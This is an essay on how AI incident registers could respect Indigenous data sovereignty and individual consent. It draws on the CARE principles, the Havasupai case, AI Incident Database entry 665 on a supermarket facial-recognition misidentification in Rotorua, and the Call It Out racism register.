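Other groups also appear in registers without helping to write the entries, but most of them cannot rely on self-determination. Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron (2024), in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, describe Indigenous peoples as "rights-holders, not stakeholders", and complain that leaders and citizens of modern states confuse self-governing peoples with minority populations. *Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles* similarly describes tribal citizenship in the United States as a political status, much like US citizenship. Blind people in Manchester, for example, may share interests and a history of discrimination, but they have no government or treaty, and no official who can refuse publication on behalf of them all.

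This matters most for authority to control, the part of CARE that depends on nationhood. Anyone can invoke the grounds for the other three principles. People who bear the risks of being in a record should gain something from it, and an editor with power over how others appear owes them an explanation. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), a review of work on fairness in how institutions collect and use data, organises such concerns under power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge, none of which requires a nation. The division is imperfect, because CARE itself ties responsibility to self-determination, but it is clear enough to guide a register.

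In *Extending the CARE Principles*, Suchikova and Nazarovets (2025) use the war in Ukraine to argue for applying the principles more widely. They report that occupying forces check people's online activity and employment records for signs of disloyalty, and that some of those checks have led to detention and disappearance. Even ordinary-looking migration statistics can help an occupier. People under occupation, Indigenous or not, need someone to ask who benefits from a dataset and who could misuse it.

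For displaced people, however, the principle of authority to control becomes each person's autonomy over personal information. The essay's main example is that Ukrainian universities hide the profiles of staff who still teach online from occupied territory. This is a sensible protection, but the university decides on it without any body that represents displaced people.

Carroll and colleagues think other movements cannot adopt Indigenous frameworks unchanged. The First Nations Information Governance Centre trademarked OCAP in 2015, partly because non-Indigenous researchers had begun to distort its terms. CARE has no such protection, and the UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* introduces it as guidance for data "involving Indigenous and marginalised communities", although the page also acknowledges its Indigenous origin. In its 2025 communiqué, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance noted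 the interest in using CARE more widely and restated its original purpose of upholding Indigenous peoples' rights in open data projects.

Applying CARE to all vulnerable groups could weaken a people's authority over reports about it. Suppose a register adopts this broader policy and consults a national anti-racism charity before publishing an entry about a First Nation. The register could then claim to have respected the principle of authority to control, even though the First Nation had refused to allow the entry. A better policy is to promise every harmed group a fair share of the benefit, an accountable editor and protection from stigma, without calling this CARE, and to reserve authority to control for peoples.

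Other groups can still acquire authority from other sources, such as law or delegation. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to consult disabled people through the organisations that represent them, but it does not give those organisations a veto. If the members of a migrant workers' association elect its officers and vote to let them handle incident reports, the officers can decide for those members. A charity whose trustees appoint one another can often give very good advice, but it cannot consent for anyone. Where no association exists, a register could convene some of the people affected by a particular system and ask them about that one entry. Their answer would bind the register only as far as it had promised, and it would not bind anyone who did not take part.

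### Living away from the nation

About 78 percent of people in the United States who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native live off tribal lands, according to *Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles*. Tribal authority is hardest to exercise there, but tribal citizens who move to a city keep their citizenship, and their tribes keep some legal powers concerning them. For example, the Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978 lets a tribe intervene when a state court considers placing one of its children in foster care, even if the family lives far from the reservation, but no comparable rule exists for data.

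*Culturally Responsive Opioid and Other Drug Prevention for American Indian/Alaska Native People* compares two health research projects, one on the Cherokee reservation and one in an urban setting. The Cherokee Nation's review board approved the reservation trial, and anyone else who wants the data, including the university partner, needs the nation's permission. Oversight of the urban project was less straightforward. *Identifying pragmatic solutions to reduce cigarette smoking prevalence in Indigenous North Americans* reports finding no specific review process for Native people living in cities away from their communities, and describes a plan to seek repeated feedback from the community instead.

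*A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* (Beans, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day meeting of 36 people about who should approve such research. Attendees gave solidarity as a basic reason for tribal nations to review research with Native people wherever it takes place. Solidarity gives a nation a reason to take an interest, but it does not settle which nation should decide when the people being studied come from dozens of nations.

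Urban Indigenous organisations can fill part of the gap. The Tucson Indian Center in Arizona has provided health care, job training and emergency housing to the city's Native community since 1963. Baysa, Lopez and Fred (2026) recall in *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms* that for years the centre collected nearly all its data to answer other people's questions, and they describe its effort to change this. Such a centre may know the harmed families better than a distant tribal council does, but it is not the government of their nations. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in Canada. Health researchers studying end-of-life care among urban Indigenous patients found that OCAP had practical limits, and they developed an alternative standard for a regional provider.

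The register can use the wording of the entry to decide whom to ask. If the entry names a nation, that nation has authority over the parts of the entry about it, wherever the family lives. If the entry refers only to Indigenous residents of a city, an urban organisation that answers to those residents is the better choice, and the register should notify the nations with many citizens there. The organisation can also represent people who identify as Indigenous but are not enrolled in any nation.

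### States that deny a people exists

Many African and Asian governments hesitate to recognise Indigenous peoples, often because they think the term is divisive. According to Barume, a people exists and keeps its full rights even if a government denies it recognition. *A framework for enhancing ethical genomic research with Indigenous communities* similarly advises researchers to respect local governance whether or not a federal or state government recognises it, and gives Native Hawaiians as an example of a people without that recognition.

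A people's rights are harder to enforce when the state refuses to recognize them as a people. Carroll and colleagues expect that peoples with no legal path to recognition will have to bring human rights cases and depend on international pressure. A register is in an easier position than a court because it can write to a people's assembly without any government's permission. If the register waited for official recognition, the state that refused it would also decide whether the harm was recorded as harm to that people.

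Editors still need a way to judge a claim, since anyone can set up a website in the name of a nation. They can ask whether members identify collectively as a people, whether the group has kept its own institutions, and whether neighbouring peoples treat it as a people. None of these criteria is conclusive, and editors will sometimes be wrong.

### Rival leaders and a council that caused the harm

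Even a recognised people may have more than one body that claims authority. In British Columbia, elected Wet'suwet'en councils signed agreements with a gas pipeline company while hereditary chiefs opposed the project. The UN Human Rights Council refers to representatives and institutions that Indigenous peoples have "duly established by themselves". This wording rules out a spokesperson appointed by a ministry, but it does not establish which of two institutions has authority when a people established both at different times for different purposes.

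When an elected council and chiefs both claim authority over a report, the editor is badly placed to settle the dispute and should not try. The people's own law may settle it, for example by giving the council authority over services and the chiefs authority over land. If it does not, the editor can ask both and publish only those details about the people that both accept. The editor can publish the facts about the system in the meantime, so that a long dispute does not protect the company.

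A harder conflict arises when the community authority deployed the system. For example, a tribal housing office might rank applicants with purchased software that wrongly rejects families who have no credit history. The council that oversees the office would ordinarily decide what a register may publish about the nation, so it would control the publication of evidence against itself.

No deployer should be able to veto the record of its own conduct, and this rule should apply to a tribal government as it does to a city or a ministry. Overriding the council looks like the outside interference that sovereignty is meant to prevent, but exempting it would treat it as less than a government. The council keeps its authority over cultural knowledge and over how the entry describes the people, preferably exercised through a body the housing office does not control, such as the nation's court or a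 council of elders. The editor judges the evidence about the software.

### Members who disagree

All this gives power to leaders, who sometimes use it to silence people. A council might block a report because it embarrasses a relative or an ally, or because the person harmed is a woman, a gay man or a political opponent. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that data sovereignty depends on assuming that Indigenous governments take a reasonably democratic approach to research, or at least do not regulate it to censor their own people.

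The objection is sound, but it applies to every government. When one state censors, the usual response is to limit what authority covers, not to conclude that states in general have none. Dividing the entry already sets such a limit. A nation can decide how a register describes the nation, but that does not give it ownership of a member's account of what happened to her, or of the facts about the system that harmed her.

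International law offers some support for this limit. Barume cites *Matson v. Canada*, in which the UN committee on discrimination against women treated it as discrimination to fail to consult Indigenous women when their rights might be affected. The committee also recalled that Indigenous individuals have a right to belong to their community in accordance with its traditions. A woman should not have to leave her nation to report a harm. The people who run a register can therefore accept reports directly from members and, when an authority refuses publication, ask whom it consulted. They should not appoint someone else to speak for the community because they dislike the answer.

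### One risk score and four nations

In a hypothetical city, software scores every call to the child-abuse hotline from 1 to 20. It counts earlier investigations and the number of people per bedroom. A legal clinic sends a register a report on 100 Indigenous families whom the city investigated after a high score. Forty belong to the River Nation, 30 to the Lake Nation, 14 to the Hill Nation and 6 to the Coast Nation. The other ten identify as Indigenous but are not enrolled in any nation.

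River has a treaty and a research review board. At Lake, an elected council and hereditary chiefs each claim the authority to decide. The state does not recognise Hill, which governs itself through an assembly. Coast runs its own family-services agency in the city, and the agency uses the same score.

1. Divide the report by subject. The editor writes up the score, its maker, its inputs and the city's use of it from the evidence. Each family decides about its own story. The names of the nations, the counts of their citizens and any description of how they house and raise children go to the nations.
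2. Find an authority for each people under that people's own rules. The editor writes to River's board, to both claimants at Lake, to Hill's assembly and to Coast's court of elders, which is independent of the agency. For the ten unenrolled families, the editor asks the city's Indigenous centre.
3. Ask each authority something definite, such as whether the entry may name the nation and give its count, and allow enough time for a meeting. Silence does not count as agreement.
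4. Check whether the answers, taken together, reveal anything that one of the peoples withheld.
5. Publish what remains, record who decided and when, and reopen the entry if the authority or its answer changes.

Suppose River and Hill agree to be named and to have their counts published. Lake's council agrees, but its chiefs refuse. Coast's elders refuse to release their count, and the centre allows a general mention. The entry can then report 100 Indigenous families, including 40 from River and 14 from Hill. Readers can work out that there are 46 other families, but not how many belong to each of the other groups.

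If Lake later settles its dispute and releases its count, the editor has to check again whether the published figures reveal Coast's. If the entry also gave the number of unenrolled families, anyone could subtract 40, 30, 14 and 10 from the total of 100 and get Coast's 6. The editor would then have to remove the total or combine Coast and the unenrolled families into a single figure of 16.

The entry still names Coast's agency as a deployer, because the elders' refusal covers the count of families, not the agency's conduct. With so few Coast families involved, neighbours might recognise one from a few details, so the editor would leave out any individual Coast case unless that family had agreed.

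## Getting consent from the person harmed and from the community

In the hotline example, the River Nation agreed that the entry could name it and give its count. That consent did not allow a company to train a chatbot on the entry. Consent applies to a particular use, and a register uses a report in six ways: recording, classifying, naming, publishing, sharing and later reuse.

Suppose a River mother tells the legal clinic about the investigation of her family. An editor records her account by saving it in the register's private files, then classifies it by choosing labels for the harm and for the people harmed. Naming means attaching her name, or her nation's, to the entry. Publishing means opening the entry to everyone, and sharing means sending it to chosen recipients, such as a regulator or another register. Later reuse is any use of the entry after that, including AI training.

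The person harmed might want the regulator to see everything and her neighbours to see nothing, so a single signature covering every use would not capture her wishes. A form with six boxes, one for each use, could also mislead her if it presented the uses as independent. For example, no register can honestly offer her both open publication and a guarantee against AI training, because strangers can copy anything on a public website. She should also have a say over the labels that describe her, but whether the score was faulty depends on the evidence.

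### The Havasupai case

The Havasupai Tribe's dispute with Arizona State University over its members' blood samples shows how consent to one use can fail to cover another. Many Havasupai had diabetes, and the tribe had welcomed the researchers because they might find a genetic cause. The form that donors signed was broader, describing research on the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". In 2003 a member of the tribe attended a doctoral presentation at the university, realised that the research had used Havasupai blood, and asked whether the student had permission. The tribe then banned the university's researchers from its land. The university eventually settled, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the remaining samples. No court ruled on whether the forms covered the later studies.

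The form's wording arguably covered the later research on schizophrenia, because schizophrenia is a medical disorder. But donors who believed they were helping with diabetes had not made an informed choice about schizophrenia research. The form did not cover the research on ancient migration, which implied that the tribe's ancestors came from Asia, whereas the Havasupai trace their origin to the Grand Canyon. The migration research affected the whole tribe, and no donor could have consented to it for everyone else.

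A register entry is less intimate than blood, and it may serve the public by exposing a bad system. But the River mother would have a similar complaint if she described her family's investigation to expose the risk score and a firm used her account to train another one. Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of a group of Māori tribal leaders concerned with data, has raised this problem. Its lead technician, Kirikowhai Mikaere, says in RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) that people supplied data without really permitting its use in AI, and she calls for free, prior consent covering data and images.

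Open publication makes such reuse likely. UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* warns that bots gathering training material for generative AI will probably collect any openly accessible Indigenous data. The post also describes an alternative, the Kaitiakitanga licence from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that built speech tools from volunteers' recordings. The licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, permits use only by people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. Guardians can cite such a licence when they refuse a company's request, but it will not stop scrapers that ignore it.

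A consent request should therefore list the register's intended purposes, and any new purpose should require a new request. Uses that were not listed should be prohibited by default.

### What free, prior and informed consent requires

Six articles of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples require free, prior and informed consent, or redress for its absence. They concern relocation (Article 10), cultural property (11), laws and administrative measures (19), land (28), hazardous materials (29) and projects affecting Indigenous territory (32). None mentions data, so the people running a register have to work out what "free", "prior", "informed" and "consent" each mean for an entry.

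Consent is **free** when nobody obtains it through pressure or deception. Articles 19 and 32 also require states to consult in good faith, through a people's own representative institutions. Pressure in a register's work will often be subtle. If the clinic that represents the River mother in court uses a meeting about her case to ask whether it can publish her story, she may think its help depends on her answer.

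**Prior** means before the act. Article 19, for example, requires states to seek consent before they adopt and implement a measure. Asking first is simple when a family brings its own report. When an editor finds the story in a newspaper, it has already been published, so the editor can seek prior consent only for the register's own uses. For entries already online, it is too late to seek prior consent even for those uses. Article 11 is a better guide to these entries because it requires redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without consent. A register could ask for consent now, then correct, restrict or remove the entry.

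The Declaration does not list what people must know for their consent to be **informed**, but the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recommends telling them the purpose, methods and potential uses of data collection. A register can best do this by showing people the draft entry in a language they use and explaining who will be able to copy it. If a register told the River mother only that it would "share your story to raise awareness", she would not know what the entry said or who could copy it.

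Consent is meaningful only if people can refuse. IHRB's *What is Free, Prior and Informed Consent (FPIC)?* argues that Indigenous peoples should control the whole consultation process and what happens after the decision. It quotes the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that the Saramaka people of Suriname must be able to give consent "in accordance with their traditions and customs".

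Whether a refusal is final depends partly on which article of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples applies. Article 10 rules out relocating Indigenous peoples without their consent, and Article 29 rules out storing hazardous materials on their land without it. Articles 19 and 32 require states to consult "in order to obtain" consent, and governments have long disputed whether this gives Indigenous peoples a veto. The United Nations' *Report on the study on implementing free, prior and informed consent* (2023) acknowledges continuing debate over whether such consent is a right, a principle or a safeguard.

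The case for applying these rules to data is strongest for songs, recordings and traditional knowledge, which Articles 11 and 31 cover almost directly. The case is also fairly clear for research in the Americas. Under the regional declaration on Indigenous rights, which the UN experts cite, states should prevent research on Indigenous peoples without their free, prior and informed consent. Consent practice for censuses is developing, and the experts report that Colombia and Brazil have each run a consent process for one.

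Beyond these areas, the norm's application to data is still disputed. In a study, the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples holds that all collection of data about Indigenous peoples should follow the norm, and that respecting it in data governance is a legal obligation. The law in most places does not go this far, and the same study notes that many states have not put the right into legislation. It is unsettled whether the norm applies to an editor who summarises a public news story, and whether a people's refusal would bind that editor. A register can still adopt the norm as its own policy.

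### Whose consent each source allows

The consent that a register can obtain depends on where the report came from.

| Source of the report | Whose consent is possible | Default |
|---|---|---|
| The person harmed | The person's own, for each use; the community authority's, for details about the people | Keep the account private until the person answers, then use it only as agreed |
| A relative or bystander | The teller's, for their own words; the harmed person's, if an editor can reach them safely | Publish facts about the system that identify nobody, and hold the rest |
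| A published news story | The harmed person's and the community authority's, for the register's own uses | Record the system's error, describe the person by class, and ask before adding a name |
| A company or regulator filing | None needed for the company's or agency's conduct; the consent of anyone whom the filing identifies | Publish the conduct, remove identifying details, and ask the community authority about any passage on its people |

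A sister who saw what happened can consent to the use of her own words, but not to exposing the person harmed. Editors need to be careful even when making contact, because a violent partner who sees a letter may learn that someone has talked. If the person harmed has died, their family and their people's customs should guide the decision. Many Aboriginal communities in Australia, for example, avoid using a dead person's name for a time.

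A filing needs to be handled differently because it may contain details that customers or claimants had no choice about sharing. A customer has not agreed to the publication of a security-camera image just because a regulator has the power to obtain it.

### Incident 665

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 665* concerns a Māori woman who went to the New World Westend supermarket in Rotorua, New Zealand, on 2 April 2024. The store was one of 25 testing a facial recognition system that compared shoppers with images of known offenders or suspects. Conchie's *Supermarket facial recognition trial* (2024), the news story behind the entry, reports that two employees told her she was banned from the store. She showed them three forms of identification, but they kept insisting that she leave. It was her birthday, and her teenage son was with her. Two trained employees must verify a match before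 anyone acts on it, so Foodstuffs, the company running the trial, apologised and blamed "a genuine case of human error".

The entry lists the woman, by name, and "Māori Community" as harmed parties. Its only source is that news report. It has no editor's note and no information about consent, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone asked her or any Māori body.

There is a good case for naming her. She spoke to the newspaper under her own name and said that she would hate anyone else to go through the same thing. Atherton and McGregor consider naming more appropriate when someone deliberately acts as a public complainant or "warning voice", which fits her well. Their current guide includes a template for an optional note explaining why editors named a harmed person. Because the note is optional and this version of the guide dates from more than two years after the incident, the editors broke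 no rule by not including one.

However, the name adds little to the entry. The description refers to her only as "a Māori woman", and her name appears as a tag that links to its own page. Replacing the name with a class such as "Māori shoppers" would not change the account of the error.

The entry's labels also don't match her account. An automated classification lists AI as the main cause and the harm as unintentional. Foodstuffs blamed its staff, and the woman told the newspaper she considered their conduct "deliberate intimidation". The "unintentional" label may mean only that nobody designed the system to misidentify her. But if an editor had shown her the draft, she could have objected, and the entry could have recorded her view beside the label.

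The evidence for harm to "Māori Community" is thinner. In RNZ's *Māori woman mistaken as thief by supermarket AI not surprising, experts say* (2024), the Māori data ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru said he believed the trial had affected other Māori. The Privacy Commissioner's office told Conchie that false matches are more likely for people of colour, particularly women. But Consumer NZ reports that staff misidentified four other people whose ethnicity is unknown. Wider harm to Māori is plausible but unproved, and Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that registers do not yet have a way to substantiate harm to a group.

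An editor who wanted collective consent would also find nobody to contact on the AI Incident Database's *Māori Community* page. It lists the incident and the other parties to it, but no organisation that speaks for Māori. Māori belong to many iwi, or tribes, and the entry does not name the harmed woman's iwi. The incident's page does include the Māori experts' reaction, but as an unreviewed "variant", a category meant for separate, similar incidents.

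The woman might later want her name removed from the AI Incident Database. The Japanese version of its terms of use, *利用規約*, sets out a detailed takedown procedure only for copyright. This would help the newspaper more than it would help her, because she does not own the copyright in an article about her. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database, reserves the right to delete harmful content but accepts no duty to do so.

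The AI Incident Database's *Privacy Policy* gives the right to request deletion to people covered by European data protection law and to residents of California, which normally excludes a shopper in Rotorua. The policy is mainly about people who visit the site or submit reports. Someone who submits an article may choose to appear as "Anonymous", but the policy makes no comparable offer to someone the article names. She could still ask the editors for removal, and they might well agree. But the ground for removal that Atherton and McGregor give is that later evidence no longer supports the involvement of AI, and a harmed person's objection doesn't meet it.

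A Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and adapt the database's records of organisations and individuals if they give credit and keep the same licence. Anyone who submits content also grants the Collaborative permanent, irrevocable permission to use it. Both permissions concern copyright, so neither can replace the consent of a woman who submitted nothing.

### Whether public news needs consent

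One defence of AIID's practice is that the story was already in the newspaper. In most democracies anyone may repeat true facts from the press, and the harm a company causes should not go unrecorded because its victim is hard to find. AIID's few editors could not hold a consent interview for every incident. The woman in Rotorua also evidently wanted people to know what had happened.

These are good reasons to record the error without waiting for permission, but weaker reasons to record her name. Readers of a local paper soon forget a story, whereas a database keeps her name searchable and lets strangers download it for purposes she never heard about. She agreed to tell a reporter about a humiliating birthday, but she did not agree to be named in a dataset. Other people in the news never agreed even to an interview, because reporters also work from court lists and police statements.

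One register cannot restore her privacy, because the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand* (2024) repeats the story with her name and the original articles are still online. She would therefore gain less from removal, but this earlier publication does not give new collections a reason to add her name.

Removing every name would also be wrong, because some people want the recognition, and a woman who chose to complain in public would become an anonymous victim. The editor can ask her, through the reporter if necessary, whether she wants to be named, and describe her by class unless she agrees. This takes one email, and is needed only when an editor wants to name a private person.

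A news story is not evidence of a people's consent either, since a reporter who interviews one Māori woman has not consulted Māori as a people. The editor could ask a Māori body whether the evidence supports the collective tag and how to word it. Until then, the entry could describe the shopper as Māori, as the news story does, without asserting harm to a whole people.

### When the person and the community authority disagree

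If the River mother wants her story published and River's research board refuses, the editor can publish her account and the evidence about the score, but not the nation's count or a description of its customs, because she and the board control different parts of the entry. If she says in her statement that she is a River citizen, the editor should leave that in, since her membership is part of who she is, but should not turn it into a tag asserting harm to the River Nation.

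Her consent has limits. If her account describes a ceremony that only certain elders may discuss, the editor should leave out that passage even though she supplied it. Article 31 of the Declaration gives her people control over such knowledge. The board may still feel ignored, particularly if everyone in the region can guess which nation is involved, so the register can offer to publish the board's own statement beside hers.

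Now suppose the board wants publication, perhaps because the nation is suing the city and needs examples, but the mother refuses. Her story should not be published. An editor should ask her separately from the board, because she may find it hard to say no to her own leaders, and consent given to please them would not be free.

Leaving out her name may not protect her. In a community of 400 people, neighbours could recognise her from "a mother of four, investigated in March". Someone she trusts should check the draft, and if she is still recognisable, the case should be left out. The board can speak for the nation about the policy, and it can release a total large enough to hide each family.

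The register can still use the city's documents or published rules to warn the public about the score. Without a publishable case, AIID's editors would probably have to file the warning as an issue rather than an incident, because an incident needs a specific event. The count of incidents would then understate the harm. That matters, but the mother should not have to give up her privacy to prevent it.

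### Whether a collective veto would hide abuse

Leaders may refuse consent because publication would expose their own role in the harm. Suppose a tribal council runs a women's shelter, and the shelter's software reveals residents' addresses to their former partners. If the council could use the nation's authority to block the whole report, the harm to these women would go unrecorded.

The Declaration does not support such a broad power. Article 22 requires states, together with Indigenous peoples, to protect Indigenous women and children from violence. Article 46 of the Declaration permits limits on the rights it sets out where these are necessary to protect the rights of others.

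The most important safeguard is to exempt personal testimony from the veto. Any resident of the shelter could then describe what happened to her, with or without giving her name. An employee could describe what she saw, as long as she did not expose a resident. This safeguard fails if everyone is too frightened to speak, so the register also needs evidence from other sources, such as the software company's security notices.

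Time limits stop a council from blocking a report by never meeting. They work where the council has a right to be heard but not to refuse, as with an entry that affects a nation but contains none of its data. The editor could publish such an entry if the council has not replied after, say, 60 days. The editor should still withhold details that need the council's permission, because silence is not consent. The editor also should not use the deadline to hurry a community that is in mourning.

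The register can also leave out community identifiers, so that an entry describes the software fault without naming the nation of the women harmed. This helps less when the harm is discrimination. An entry on a facial recognition system that misidentified Māori more often than other shoppers would omit the harm if it mentioned only "customers". A broader term such as "Indigenous shoppers" would keep the discrimination visible, but for a case in Rotorua, every reader would know it meant Māori. If the evidence of bias is good, the editor should report the bias as a fact about the system and leave out only further detail about the people.

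Finally, there should be a way to appeal a refusal. Article 40 of the Declaration calls for fair procedures in disputes between Indigenous peoples and other parties, and for remedies when someone infringes individual or collective rights. The editor is a poor judge of an appeal because they want to publish the entry. The nation's own court or elders should hear it if they are independent of the council. Otherwise, the register and the nation could agree in advance on a panel of people from other Indigenous nations. The panel would decide whether a disputed detail is about the people or the council's conduct. It should not be able to override a refusal to release sacred knowledge.

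Even with these safeguards, some harms would go unrecorded, particularly where the only evidence is knowledge that a people keeps to itself. A register's operators have to accept these gaps if they respect a people's authority over its own knowledge.

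## Building a reporting channel for people who distrust institutions

Rules about consent protect people only after they have told someone what happened. The River mother may know that the city wronged her and still tell nobody outside her family. A register can reduce this kind of underreporting by changing how it takes reports.

The best evidence on how to build such a channel comes from registers of racism and of mistreatment in health care, so applying it to AI means arguing by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because some of the institutions people distrust, including hospitals, police forces and welfare agencies, also buy AI systems.

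### Why people stay silent

Many people fear retaliation. *If you don't think racism exists come take a walk with us* (Allison, Cunneen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a year of reports to Call It Out, an Australian register of racism against Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. One Aboriginal man wrote that he lost his job a week after telling his chief executive it was racist to call a colleague's account of her family history "divisive". A woman wrote that she barely challenged a colleague's racist remarks while they were travelling because he was her supervisor for the day and they were alone in a remote area. Another man wrote that he would not report online abuse to the police because they were more likely to mock or target him. Nobody has tested these accounts against the other side's version, but they can still deter other people, who will judge the risk of complaining by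 the stories they have heard.

Others expect a complaint to fail. *In Plain Sight* (Turpel-Lafond, 2020), a review of racism against Indigenous patients in British Columbia, surveyed Indigenous and non-Indigenous people about their care. Thirty-one percent of Indigenous respondents said they never felt safe to speak up when a provider treated them inappropriately, compared with 13 percent of non-Indigenous respondents. The main barriers to complaining were the expectations that nobody would believe them, that they would be treated poorly throughout the process, and that complaining would make no difference. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages do not describe everyone in the province.

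The review also found good reasons for this pessimism. Investigators relied heavily on patient records, which the accused staff had written, and could not verify some reports of racism because the records did not mention it. The colleges that regulate health professionals made critical findings more often when another health worker had complained than when a patient or relative had. A family who complained about a risk score could have the same problem with evidence, because the agency may hold the only record of the score. Australian schools have a similar history. In the National Justice Project's *Racism targeting First Nations children rises significantly in Australian schools*, the criminologist Chris Cunneen describes "repeated complaints going unaddressed".

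Few complaints reach the official system in British Columbia. Turpel-Lafond's review identified only 355 complaints involving Indigenous people in the files of health authorities and professional colleges between 2017 and 2019, or about 118 a year. The review analyzed health data for about 185,000 Indigenous people, which works out to roughly one complaint a year for every 1,600 of them. The files did not always record that a patient was Indigenous, so the true number was higher. But in a First Nations health survey from 2015–17, 31 percent of adults said they had personally experienced racism in the previous year. Although that figure includes racism outside health care, the gap between it and the complaint rate is too large for poor record-keeping alone to explain.

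Some people want to complain but do not know where to go. One woman told Call It Out that a police officer ignored her when she asked how to make a statement against another officer, whom she accused of beating her daughters. A parliamentary inquiry into racism against Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people heard that reporting systems were fragmented, slow and often culturally unsafe, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *$2 million investment for Call It Out First Nations racism register*. The inquiry's final report recommended another avenue for reporting racist content besides the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, as The Queenslander's *Nation urged to confront generational impact of racism* (2026) describes. Choosing where to report is even harder when AI causes the harm. A privacy regulator, an ombudsman, a human rights commission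 or a court might handle a complaint about a wrong risk score, and each may send the family to another.

People also worry about where their information will go. Several Indigenous respondents in British Columbia told Turpel-Lafond's review that they were afraid to visit or give birth in hospital because social workers might take their children. Twenty-six percent felt "not at all safe" with hospital social workers. An Aboriginal mother in New South Wales told Call It Out that a doctor had said her baby's birth was automatically "high risk" because the health system listed them both as Aboriginal. She decided to be careful about what she told her midwife because she knew that health services worked with child protection and police.

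Immigrants have a similar reason for caution. In 2025 the US agency that runs Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, gave immigration authorities personal data on enrollees, and a group of states sued to stop it. Someone who learned of this might reasonably avoid any form that asks for a name and address. These cases explain why people avoid reporting, but they do not show how many reports a register loses as a result.

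In the British Columbia survey, 85 percent of Indigenous respondents thought a safe and accessible feedback process was very important for improving care, but only 48 percent thought the same about collecting data on Indigenous people. A register presented mainly as a data project may therefore put off people who would gladly use it to complain.

### How Call It Out takes reports

The University of Technology Sydney (UTS) leads the Call It Out register through its Jumbunna Institute for Indigenous Education and Research. The institute's partner is the National Justice Project, a non-profit legal service. UTS's *Call It Out Racism Register* explains that the partners began work in 2019. Australians could already report Islamophobia and antisemitism to community registers, but no national equivalent existed for racism against First Nations people. The register opened on 21 March 2022.

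Allison and colleagues describe the register as independent and Indigenous-controlled. Lindon Coombes, Jumbunna's director, stresses that reports go to an Indigenous-led institute where most of the staff are Indigenous (Brennan, 2026, *National register documenting racism against First Peoples secures $2 million*). This gives Indigenous people far more control than they have over an AI incident register. But an institute inside a public university is not the community authority for any of the hundreds of peoples whose members may appear in its records.

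The form has 16 questions, some multiple-choice and some open-ended, covering what happened, where and when, who was involved, and how the person responded. To count as a registration, a report must include the reporter's name, an email address or phone number, agreement to the use of anonymised information, and answers to three questions about the incident. The other questions are optional. This keeps the form short for someone who is upset, but it leaves gaps in the data. In 2023–24, only 57 percent of reporters gave the state or territory.

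Call It Out requires a name, so its reports are confidential rather than anonymous. Its staff know who made each report but promise not to tell anyone. The researchers also remove details that could identify victims or perpetrators before they publish, except in some cases that are already public. An app followed in early 2024, and its makers designed it not to collect personal information from the user's phone.

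One registration can describe a single insult or years of unfair treatment by an institution, so it suits harms that have no clear date. The AI Incident Database tends to exclude such harms because of its rule about specific events.

Between 21 March 2023 and 20 March 2024, the register received 479 registrations that met the minimum threshold. Staff removed 23 from people who had used the form to promote racism and three valid reports of racism against people who were not Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. The remaining 453 are called "validated" because they passed these checks, not because anyone had investigated the events and found the reports true.

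Witnesses made 62 percent of the reports, First Nations people who had directly experienced racism made 31 percent, and friends or relatives made 7 percent. The share from people directly affected fell by 11 percentage points from the previous year. Allison and colleagues suggest that the 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament may explain the change, because witnesses saw so much racism online and in the media during the campaign. The form did not ask witnesses and relatives whether they were Indigenous until March 2024, so the total share of reports from Indigenous people is unknown.

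### What the answers can and cannot show

Call It Out records how people responded to the racism they reported. Talking with family and friends made up 34 percent of the answers, going to an anti-discrimination body 6 percent, and going to the police 3 percent. In another 10 percent of answers, people said that nothing could be done, and in 9 percent, that they had not known what to do.

These percentages are shares of answers, not of people, so the 3 percent for the police does not mean that only 3 percent of victims went to the police. If one person talks to her family, the police and an anti-discrimination body, and another talks only to his family, the police account for one of four answers, or 25 percent, although half the people went to the police. Of the 284 people who answered the question, 123 gave more than one answer. Another 169 reporters skipped it.

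The group is also self-selected, since it consists of people who knew about Call It Out and were willing to give their names, and most of them were witnesses. Their answers therefore can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole Indigenous population. They do show that many people who would use a community register had not taken the same matter to an official body, which is a good reason to build such a register.

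The latest annual report covers the year to 20 March 2025 and contains 442 validated reports, slightly fewer than the year before. According to the National Justice Project's *Significant increase in reports of racism targeting First Nations children*, 26 percent of them (about 115) concerned children and young people up to the age of 19, up from 16 percent (about 72) the year before. This could mean that racism against children had grown, or that more families and teachers had heard of the register. Reporters classed 52 percent of incidents as systemic. Cunneen cautions that the data give only "a partial story" and considers the written accounts more valuable than the totals.

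### Government money and independence

Call It Out ran for its first four years on its partners' resources and pro bono help. In September 2026 the federal government promised it up to A$2 million. The money will support the register's work and pay for an online dashboard that, according to NITV's *'Racism is a scourge'* (2026), will show patterns of racism.

The grant is awkward for the register because people use it to report police, hospitals and child-protection services. In 2024–25, 20 percent of the perpetrators identified were institutions or organisations. A register that depends on one large grant might soften its criticism of governments even if no minister asks it to. Some people may also stop reporting if they suspect that officials can now see their names. There is no sign that officials can, but the government's announcement does not set out the grant's conditions or rule out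 access to reports. The partners could reassure people by publishing the agreement, which should bar the government from seeing individual reports and from approving findings before publication.

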